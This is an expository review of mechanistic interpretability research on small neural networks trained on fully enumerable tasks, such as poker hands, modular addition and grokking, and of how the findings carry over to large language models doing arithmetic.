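The white stays in two pieces until the output weights map the two ends of the bent line onto each other. The mergers in Montúfar and colleagues' construction happen the same way. Recanatesi and colleagues' finding that ReLUs expand the data while weights compress them also fits this pattern. Naitzat and colleagues computed Betti numbers only once per layer, so their results cannot show whether the weights or the ReLUs caused the decrease.

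The egg also shows that classes can become linearly separable without becoming topologically simpler. If a C-shaped band of one class curves around a disc of the other, both classes are topologically simple, since each is a single piece with no holes, but no straight line can separate them. Betti numbers are therefore related to linear separability but do not measure it.

Layer width explains part of the disagreement. Folding needs free directions, and some of Naitzat and colleagues' networks had none. Their MNIST network compressed 50 columns into ten neurons, so its first affine map had to discard at least 40 directions. Their Banknotes network did have free directions, because it mapped four columns to ten neurons. On the nine discs, they found that layers of six neurons simplified the data faster than layers of 50, and that a layer of three forced a large change. On the other artificial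 shapes, width made little difference.

The poker networks had a first layer far wider relative to their input, with 100 neurons for ten columns. Hands that activate the same neurons can merge only if those neurons' weights span fewer than ten dimensions, which normally requires fewer than ten active neurons. With random weights, about half of the 100 would be active. The first ReLU layer therefore probably merged few hands, if any, unless training left most of its neurons inactive.

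Estimated Betti numbers can also fall without any points merging, because the estimates come from finite samples. In the egg, the fold reduces the distance between x = −2 and x = 2 from 5.7 to 4.5 but keeps the points distinct. If later layers bring them closer still, the estimate will eventually count them as part of one piece.

In the leaky ReLU network trained on MNIST, the complexity of the handwritten zeros fell from 340 after the first layer to 1 after the eighth. Changes in distance probably account for nearly all of this fall, because leaky ReLU is one-to-one, and a weight matrix with ten inputs and ten outputs merges points only if it completely flattens some direction, which is very unlikely. Merging may still explain why ordinary ReLUs simplified the data faster, but Naitzat and colleagues say that they did not investigate the mechanism. They speculate in closing that networks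 use both many-to-one maps and extra width.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could count mergers directly, without choosing a distance ε, on a task whose inputs can all be listed. The 11,880 four-card deals that Beck and colleagues labelled by whether they contain a pair would be enough. Each deal has eight columns, so researchers could train some networks with eight neurons per layer, which leaves no free directions in the first layer, and others with 100.

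The researcher would count how many distinct points the 11,880 deals occupy before and after the ReLU in every layer, and how many deals a linear probe labels correctly at each step. An untrained network would provide the baseline. If folding is enough to separate the labels, the probe's score in the wide networks should rise at ReLUs that merge no deals. If separation depends on merging, the score should rise only at ReLUs that merge deals with the same label. The narrow networks should merge more deals under either account, so their results alone could not distinguish the two.

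Exact counts would miss deals that end up very close together without coinciding. To catch these, the researcher should also measure the ratio of same-label distances to different-label distances between deals, before and after each weight matrix and ReLU. If the ratio fell mostly at the weight matrices, trained networks would be working like the egg, where the ReLUs bend the line and the next weights bring its ends together.

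## What can be learned when every possible input is tested?

When a task's inputs can all be listed, a researcher can compare a proposed account of a network with the network itself on every input, and a single exception shows that the account is wrong or incomplete. A random sample can miss rare exceptions. Suppose an account of a poker network failed only on royal flushes, which make up 480 of the 311,875,200 ordered hands. About one time in five, a sample of a million random hands would include no royal flush, and the test would find no errors in the account.

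### Two early tasks, with 64 and 432 inputs

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation, the procedure that researchers still use to calculate how each weight should change in training. In one demonstration, they trained a network to detect whether the second half of a string of six binary digits mirrored the first, as in 011110. They trained it on all 64 possible strings, eight of which are symmetrical.

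The network had two hidden neurons. Mirrored positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, and the three sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4. In simplified form, one hidden neuron computed

z = (x₁ − x₆) + 2(x₂ − x₅) + 4(x₃ − x₄)

and the other computed −z. Each bracket is −1, 0 or 1. If the input is symmetrical, all three are 0 and so is z. Otherwise z cannot be 0, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1, so the smaller terms can never cancel the largest one. A negative bias kept both hidden neurons off when z was 0. Any asymmetry turned one of them on, and that neuron switched the output off.

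Listing all 64 inputs shows why the ratio matters. With three equal sizes, z would be 0 whenever both halves contained the same number of ones, so the network would call 20 inputs symmetrical instead of eight. With the ratio 1:2:3, it would misclassify only two inputs, 110100 and 001011. A test on 20 different inputs chosen at random would miss both 47% of the time.

The MONK's problems, which Sebastian Thrun and colleagues published in 1991, used a larger table to compare learning programs. Each row describes a robot by six attributes with 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 possible values, which gives 432 possible rows. Each of the three problems has its own known rule. The first accepts a robot if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red, so a program has to detect equal values in two columns, as it does for a pair in poker. The second accepts the 142 robots for which exactly two of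 the six attributes have their first value. The third combines simpler conditions, and about 5% of its training labels were deliberately wrong.

The programs learned from between 122 and 169 rows, depending on the problem, and the researchers then tested them on all 432 possible rows, so each score was an exact count of errors. In the third problem, some training labels were wrong but the test labels all followed the true rule, so a program that had fitted the wrong labels scored lower.

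### Reading the weights of bridge networks

Bridge has a similar structure to poker, but there are about 5.4 × 10²⁸ ways to deal 52 cards to four players. In *Learning without human expertise*, Mossakowski and Mańdziuk trained networks to predict how many of the 13 tricks one pair of players will take if all four hands are face up and everyone plays perfectly. A search program had already calculated the answers for 717,102 deals. The researchers used 100,000 of these for training and another 100,000 for testing.

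Mossakowski and Mańdziuk's simplest successful network had one input for each card, 25 hidden neurons and one output. In networks trained on deals without a trump suit, four connections were far stronger than the rest, and all four came from aces. In the network they show, these four weights had absolute values between 24 and 27, and the next largest was 6.5. Another four hidden neurons each responded mainly to the high cards of one suit, and in these neurons the queen and king mattered more than the ace. They found the same kinds of pattern in four networks that started from different random weights.

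Many of these patterns make sense to human players. In a network with no hidden layer, the weights, scaled to run from 0 to 4, were about 4.0 for an ace, 2.6 for a king, 1.7 for a queen and 1.0 for a jack. Players traditionally count 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the same cards. Mossakowski and Mańdziuk suggest in *Neural Networks and the Estimation of Hands' Strength in Contract Bridge* that the neurons for high cards deal with finesses, plays that depend on which opponent holds a missing high card.

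They offer this as a hypothesis, which the weights alone cannot confirm. The best 25-neuron network predicted the exact number of tricks in only 35% of deals without trumps. The four networks that shared patterns agreed with one another on 61% of deals. A description that fits all four therefore leaves out whatever made them disagree on the other 39%, and there are too many deals to test them all and find where the description fails.

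### Modular addition and its table

Modular addition has become the standard enumerable task for this kind of work. To add two numbers modulo p, add them and keep the remainder after dividing by p, as a clock does with hours. The full table for p = 5 has 25 entries:

| a + b (mod 5) | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
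| a = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. They trained a small transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Unlike Keup and Helias, who set generalisation aside, they could examine the network on the complete table and still see how it handled pairs left out of training. The inputs were one-hot, so the coding did not indicate that 5 comes after 4.

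The network fitted its training pairs quickly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022 on several small algorithmic tasks.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle and the sum as a rotation. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The first layer of weights turns a into the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The middle of the network then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

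cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

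Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, so that each step is 72°. The number 3 becomes 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 becomes 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The identities give −0.81 and 0.59, which are the cosine and sine of 144°. The scores are:

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The answer is 2, as in the table.

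With p = 113 and one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours on the circle 0.998. The network instead used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. If the waves are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

### How well does the account fit?

Nanda and colleagues used the complete table to analyze the network as well as to test it. They found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the network's results on the full 113 × 113 grid. The network produced more than 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each addition problem. A weighted sum of five cosine waves explained 95% of the variance in these scores.

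The researchers could describe 433 of the 512 neurons well using a single frequency each. Replacing those neurons with the matching parts of their formula raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies from the scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

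These interventions go further than the silencing experiment on the poker networks because they replace neurons with specific predicted values. The account is still approximate, since it leaves 5% of the variance in the scores and 79 neurons without a good description, but the deletions suggest that most of this remainder does not help the network.

### What happens during grokking

Because they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could also track the algorithm during training, before it affected test accuracy. They measured the loss with only the key frequencies left in the scores, and the training loss with only those frequencies removed. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation algorithm gradually formed while test loss stayed flat. Test performance jumped only afterwards,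 when the memorised solution faded.

The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks all weights and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together, without the delay. So a sudden rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a network has suddenly changed how it works.

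### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always find this algorithm, which they call the clock. They used p = 59 and compared two kinds of one-layer transformer. One had ordinary attention, in which the inputs determine how much of each number's information is passed on. The other gave both numbers constant, equal attention. The clock multiplies values that come from a and b, which ordinary attention makes possible. With constant attention, the network has to rely on its ReLUs.

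According to Zhong and colleagues, the second kind of network starts with the same points on a circle but averages them, which gives a point inside the circle. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the points at 216° and 288° have their midpoint at 252°. For 0 + 2, which has the same answer, the midpoint is at 72°. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, and every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line. The network therefore has to find which line the midpoint is on, regardless of the side. The lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza.

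Treating opposite directions alike takes only an absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute. This is folding in Montúfar and colleagues' sense.

The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and the pizza method multiplies every score by this number. The right answer still wins, but by less when the two points are nearly opposite:

| Sum (mod 5, k = 1) | Direction of midpoint | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
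|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 4 | 252° | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 72° | 1.00 | 0.31 |

A complete table of scores can distinguish the clock and pizza methods, but a complete table of answers cannot, because in exact arithmetic both methods answer all 3,481 sums modulo 59 correctly. Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and fitted both formulas to its scores. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy because it failed on pairs at nearly opposite points. Three circles together gave 91.4% because these imperfect copies of the method compensated for one another's errors.

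As the researchers increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from pizza-like to clock-like behaviour, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Many runs fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future work.

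### Are they really different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and ran PCA on each group's preactivations for every pair of inputs. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc. Averaging produces a disc, whereas the clock algorithm should place the points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the clock does not occur naturally.

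Their own results still include two geometries, a disc and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). When they gave an ordinary network the two numbers' representations side by side, its preactivations varied equally in four directions and formed the torus. They treat the disc as a flattened torus and put both shapes in one class.

The two sides draw their evidence from different stages of the calculation. The disc describes what reaches the first ReLUs, while Zhong and colleagues' formulas describe the final scores. Two networks could share the first stage and differ later. So the disagreement is partly about how similar two calculations must be to count as one algorithm. More testing cannot settle that question, because both groups already have every possible input.

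Earlier accounts of how neural networks perform modular addition conflicted. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that ordinary one-layer networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. It proposes a single, more abstract algorithm that covers both kinds of network.

### Multiplication and other groups

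Researchers also need a suitable way to analyze a complete table. Networks can grok modular multiplication, but in earlier studies they seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the studies' use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. With the version designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 = 2³ and 4 = 2², so 3 × 4 = 2⁵ = 2. The powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so the exponents are added modulo 4.

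Both operations are examples of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The rule must be associative, one element, the identity, must leave all the others unchanged, as 0 does in addition, and every element must have an inverse. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised the rotation algorithm to other groups, including the ways of rearranging a set of objects.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks trained on group operations also represent facts about the group that are not part of the task. One such fact is which elements form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the even numbers form a subgroup under addition modulo 100, because two even numbers always add up to an even number. The researchers trained linear probes to detect whether both inputs belonged to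 a particular subgroup. For comparison, they trained other probes to detect whether both inputs belonged to a random set of the same size.

The probes generally detected subgroups much better than they detected random sets, especially in later layers, but the results varied between runs. For the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the probes detected no subgroup in transformers that learned the task within 20 to 50 passes, but they did in those that needed more than 100. Examining only one trained network could therefore have led to either conclusion.

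The researchers found no sign that the networks treated the identity element as special. Accuracy on sums with the identity rose together with accuracy on all other sums. The networks also failed when the researchers combined the identity with an element they had left out of training, but this test was probably impossible to pass. Each element has its own one-hot input, and if that input is always 0 in training, the examples give no information about which element it stands for. The first test is more informative, but the identity appears in only 239 of the 14,400 pairs for five objects, so a special rule for it would simplify a network's task only slightly.

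### A known rule is not a known mechanism

In poker and modular addition, researchers know the labelling rule and have to discover what the network does. In a 2023 public challenge, Stephen Casper withheld the rule. He supplied a small transformer that had learned to label pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1, and asked others to find the rule. The network labelled 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly.

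Two researchers worked out most of the network's mechanism but not the original rule. They found that the network looked up two stored values for each of the two input numbers and added the corresponding values to get two totals. It answered 1 only if both totals passed a threshold. The stored values followed the shape of the labelled regions but contained no formula for it, so the researchers argued that the network had memorised a compressed copy of the table. If so, no analysis of the weights could recover the original rule, because the network had not learned it.

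The full table also shows that the solvers' two-threshold description is incomplete. It matched 97.9% of the answers from a simplified network whose attention they had fixed, but only 91.5% of those from the original. It disagreed with the original network on about 1,080 pairs, while that network made only about 180 mistakes. The solvers thought that the original network's varying attention slightly shifted the totals near the thresholds. The simplified network's errors did lie near the thresholds, but the solvers did not regard this as proof.

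The same difference could go unnoticed in the poker networks. A network could label every straight correctly by measuring how far apart the ranks are, as the hand-built network does, or by storing each of the ten possible runs separately. Someone who knows the definition of a straight might look only for the first mechanism.

### Brute force and shorter proofs

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding the network could make the proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and four numbers was the longest sequence for which they could feasibly check every input.

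The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most. Attention is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. Gross and colleagues used this explanation, in varying detail, to write 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 networks |
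|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's overall structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the detailed account as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses a theorem that if a transformer of this type is right on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine them. This leaves far fewer cases to check. The third proof replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations based on the account of attention and copying.

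The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the account leaves out. The error in each part may be tiny, but if nobody knows how the errors combine, the proof must allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer at once. Gross and colleagues call this the main obstacle to short proofs. They also found that the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short calculation. A complete list of answers gives the tightest guarantee, but it is too long to meet this standard.

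Poker has few enough possible hands that a network can be tested on all of them. One of Keup and Helias's networks needs about 24,000 operations per hand, so testing all 311,875,200 ordered hands would take about 7.5 trillion operations, roughly a nineteenth of what Gross and colleagues needed for one network. This would give an exact error count for every class, including hands outside the UCI file, but would not explain the errors.

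### Why agreement on every input is not enough

As the two XOR networks showed, an account can match every output and still be wrong about how the network produces it. A lookup table matches every output without describing any calculation, and a formula can have the same weakness. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained transformers on a rule that takes the XOR of three binary digits, but withheld the answer for one of the eight patterns. Some of the networks learned the missing answer from its effects on later steps. For two of them, Gray fitted a polynomial to the outputs with no error and recovered XOR. But a full polynomial in three binary digits has eight coefficients, so it can fit any eight outputs exactly. The fit identifies the function without showing how the networks compute it, and Gray accordingly does not claim to have found the only possible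 circuit.

Comparing hidden layers on every input helps, but different calculations can also agree in their hidden layers. One of the poker constructions finds s, the number of matching pairs of cards, by comparing the cards two at a time with 30 neurons. Another uses 39 neurons and finds s by counting the cards of each rank. Both can start from one-hot inputs, and both give the same s for every possible hand. A linear probe for s would therefore work perfectly on either hidden layer, and testing it on all 311,875,200 hands would not show which network the layer came from.

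Silencing a few neurons would distinguish the two networks. If the researcher silences the three neurons that compare the first two cards in the 30-neuron network, that network will miss the pair whenever those two cards match, whatever their rank, which happens in a tenth of one-pair hands. Silencing the three neurons that count nines in the other network would make it miss every pair of nines, wherever the nines appear, which affects a thirteenth of one-pair hands. With a complete list of hands, the researcher can predict exactly which answers should change and check that no others do.

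Even when every possible hand can be tested, the possible interventions are unlimited, because a neuron's activation can take any value in a continuous range. Silencing a neuron can also put a layer into a state that no hand would produce. An explanation of the network that holds for every hand and many interventions may therefore still fail for an intervention that hasn't been tested.

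## Do findings from small enumerable tasks hold in larger networks?

Whether a finding holds in larger networks depends on what it is about. Some findings are about the task, such as which labels the training examples leave undetermined, and a limit that follows from the task should apply to networks of every size. Others are about the algorithm a network learns, such as addition by rotation, or the geometry of its layers, such as folds at the ReLUs. Training produces both the algorithm and the geometry, so they can change with a network's size, architecture and data. So far, the evidence from larger networks is fairly good for some properties of tasks, mixed for algorithms and thin for geometry.

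### How much can the training examples reveal?

Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained transformers of three sizes on tables of about 100 cells to see whether regularities found in the smallest networks held in larger ones. The paper claims that using small networks on enumerable tasks lets researchers calculate the best expected accuracy any predictor could achieve, change one property of a task while provably keeping the others fixed, read every weight directly, and repeat each experiment hundreds of times. The calculation and the controlled changes require a task whose inputs a computer can list. Reading every weight and running hundreds of repeats require a small network, so they stop being practical long before 50 million parameters.

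The repeats matter because single runs are unreliable. In an earlier study, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained 300 small transformers with one processor thread and then with four. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. It made 49 networks switch between grokking and not grokking, although the total that grokked rose only from 74 to 81.

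Ootani calls the best expected accuracy on the held-out cells the recoverability ceiling. To calculate it, a researcher states a set of possible rules and keeps those that agree with the training examples. Any of the remaining rules could be the true one, so the ceiling is the average accuracy of the best possible guesses across them.

The main example is a modular addition table with ten rows and ten columns, from which Ootani held out 30 cells. In some versions, these included one or more complete rows. If the digit 3 never appears as the first number in training, the examples do not reveal what a 3 in that position stands for, so a predictor can only guess the ten cells in its row. With one missing row, a predictor can work out 20 of the held-out cells and has to guess ten. The published ceilings match a guess that is right one time in seven, as it would be for sums modulo 7:

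(20 + 10 × 1/7) / 30 = 0.71

With no missing rows the ceiling is 1.00, and with two and three it is 0.43 and 0.14.

The ceiling depends on which rules the researcher considers possible. Someone who knew the labels were ordinary sums could fill in the missing row, because 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. A network with a built-in bias toward such rules could therefore score above the ceiling.

### No violations in 144 runs

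Ootani trained networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters from scratch, using the same tables, training settings and limit of 15,000 passes through the data for all three sizes. Each condition had 12 runs, for a total of 360. Ootani fixed the predictions and the criteria for judging them before starting. A run counted as having grokked if its accuracy on the held-out cells was at least 70% at two consecutive checks.

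| Missing rows | Ceiling | Correct cells needed to count as a violation | Grokked, 12,000 parameters | Grokked, 1 million | Grokked, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Impossible | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 30 of 30 | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 23 of 30 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 13 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The third column follows from the statistical test that Ootani used, at the usual 5% level and with a correction for making 144 comparisons.

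None of the 144 runs significantly exceeded its ceiling, whatever the size of the network. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ceiling in 36 of the runs was 1.00, which no network can exceed, and in the others the test counted a violation only when a network scored far above its ceiling. Ootani acknowledges that the test can only under-report excesses and argues that this strengthens the result, but finding no violations is less convincing when a test tends to miss them.

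The test setup also explains part of the fall in grokking from the top of the table to the bottom, because the ceiling is below the 70% that counts as grokking when two or three rows are missing. One of the smallest networks still reached 70% with two rows missing, which is possible because the ceiling is an average over many rules and a single run can exceed it.

Ootani predicted that larger networks would fall further short of their ceilings, but with one row missing, networks of all three sizes grokked about equally often.

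The result also depends on the choice of score. Ootani used each network's accuracy at the end of training. Using the highest accuracy at any point in training instead produced four apparent violations, all with three missing rows. Training included about 150 accuracy checks, and the best of 150 noisy scores on 30 cells will often be high by luck.

### Larger networks coped worse with conflicting codes

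In another experiment, Ootani built tasks in which a code converts each digit to another digit before the addition. The two positions in a sum can use different codes. The role-conflict distance is the smallest number of swaps that turns one code into the other. At a distance of 0, every digit means the same in both positions. At a distance of 4, five of the ten digits mean different things in the two positions, and at 8, nine do.

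| | 12,000 parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0: median number of passes before grokking | 700 | 900 | 2,300 |
| Distance 4: runs that grokked | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Distance 8: runs that grokked | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Correlation between distance and time to grok | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last row uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Ootani had required at least 0.5, so by that criterion the regularity held at every size. For the largest networks, though, 0.84 is exactly the value that results when all 12 runs at distance 0 grok and no other run does. That result shows that conflict hinders grokking, but not that a distance of 8 is worse than 4.

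The most surprising result is that larger networks coped worse. A setting that suits a small network could simply be wrong for a large one, so Ootani ran 44 more tests at 50 million parameters. Reducing the learning rate to a third or a tenth of its original value still allowed every run at distance 0 to grok, but only one of 24 runs at distance 4 did. Tripling the length of training produced one success in 12. (The passage on these tests gives the smallest networks' rate at distance 4 as 1 in 12, whereas the main results give 7 in 12.)

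This regularity probably depends on the architecture as well as the task. A transformer starts with the same vector for a 3 wherever it appears, so two meanings for one digit interfere with each other. A fully connected network with one-hot inputs has separate weights for every column. Recoding one column would only change which weight belongs to which digit, so the task would be just as easy to learn.

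### The weight-decay pattern

The pattern that did not hold was the finding in Ootani's earlier study that a moderate amount of weight decay worked best. In that study, 20% of networks grokked without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0.

The new experiment reproduced the rise but not the fall. At 0.01, fewer runs grokked as the networks got larger, from 10 of 12 to 8 and then 1. At 0.1 and 0.3, every run grokked at every size. Since the fall was missing even at 12,000 parameters, Ootani concludes that it came from the original training procedure rather than the task. That procedure started from a network already trained on text.

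A simpler possible explanation is that the fall occurs at higher weight decay than the new experiment tested. That experiment stopped at 0.3, whereas the earlier networks failed at 1.0. Ootani writes that the earlier study saw the fall "over this same grid", but the earlier study's published results do not include 0.3.

### The network grew, but the table did not

All three networks learned from tables of about 100 cells. The experiment with missing rows left 70 cells for training, so the largest network had roughly 700,000 parameters for each example. This is very different from training large networks on text or images. The results suggest that limits calculated from a small table also apply to a large network that learns the same table, but they do not show how to calculate such limits for a task with too many inputs to list.

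Ootani states this limitation and proposes the opposite experiment, in which the network stays the same while the task grows until researchers can only estimate the ceiling. Card tasks would suit this experiment because researchers can enlarge the deck in small steps, as Beck and colleagues did.

The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who discloses that an AI system helped draft the text, write the code and run the experiments. It credits all three regularities to the earlier study, but only one of them, the weight-decay pattern, is among the six findings listed in that study. The paper's results are best treated as provisional until other researchers repeat the work.

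### Do language models add by rotation?

Even small networks do not always add numbers in the same way. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied treated numbers as angles, but Ootani found that a transformer with 12,000 parameters could learn modular addition without placing the digits on a circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the rotation method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the problems were enumerable even though the models had learned from ordinary text. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

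The researchers found that they could approximate a model's representation of a number a by multiplying a matrix by nine values:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T, called a period, places the number on a circle where positions repeat every T steps. On the circle with period 10, 7, 17 and 47 share a position, so the position on this circle gives the last digit. The first value, a itself, adds a straight line. Moving along the line while going around a circle traces a helix.

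These periods fit the decimal system. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed for addition modulo 113 uses periods of about 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2, which are unrelated to decimal digits. So language models also represent numbers as angles, but with different periods.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the helix's prediction for another number. They then measured how much the model's score for the new correct answer rose. Inserting the real representation of the new number raised the score by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, a PCA summary with as many dimensions as the helix by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09.

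In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm, but their evidence fits any method that starts with two helices and ends with a third. They also mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with a set of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

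### Six months after August

Questions about months offer a sharper comparison because the calendar is modular. Six months after August (month 8) is February (month 2), since 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. A model that worked like the small networks would rotate directly around a circle of 12 months.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months in two steps. It first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 to February. It does the same with weekdays and hours.

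The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a small set of directions that carried the result, then copied only the part of the activations along those directions. When they copied from "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Copying from months into sums produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never made the model answer with a month.

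The model sometimes answers 114 instead of 14, plausibly because the two numbers have the same position on every circle. They differ by 100, and all the periods that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide evenly into 100. The model can distinguish them only by using information from outside the circles.

The mechanism is also surprisingly small, relying mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of the total. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons of that kind in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

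| | Small transformer, modulo 113 | Llama-3.1-8B, months |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Part of one addition table | Ordinary text |
| Periods | Unrelated to decimal digits | 2, 5, 10 and other divisors of 100 |
| Where the remainder appears | In the addition itself | In a later step |

Researchers knew what to look for in the larger network because they knew the small network's algorithm, but the larger network used a different one. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in detail and warn that other models may work differently.

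### When periodic features mean little

Researchers often look for these angles by applying a Fourier transform to a model's representations of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A spike at period 10 means that something repeats every ten numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined and in much older methods for representing words. It also found them in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved.

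A spike therefore does not show that a model has organised numbers in a usable way. Numbers ending in 3 may differ on average from those ending in 4, which is enough to produce a spike, but individual numbers may vary too much for a flat boundary to separate the two groups. To check for this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a number's last digit, with 0 meaning chance and 100 meaning perfect accuracy. The probes scored 85 on a transformer and close to 0 on an LSTM, an older type of language model, trained on the same text, although the LSTM had the larger spike.

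This criticism applies to studies that rely on spikes alone, but not to experiments in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the answer, as Nanda, Kantamneni, Feucht and their colleagues all did.

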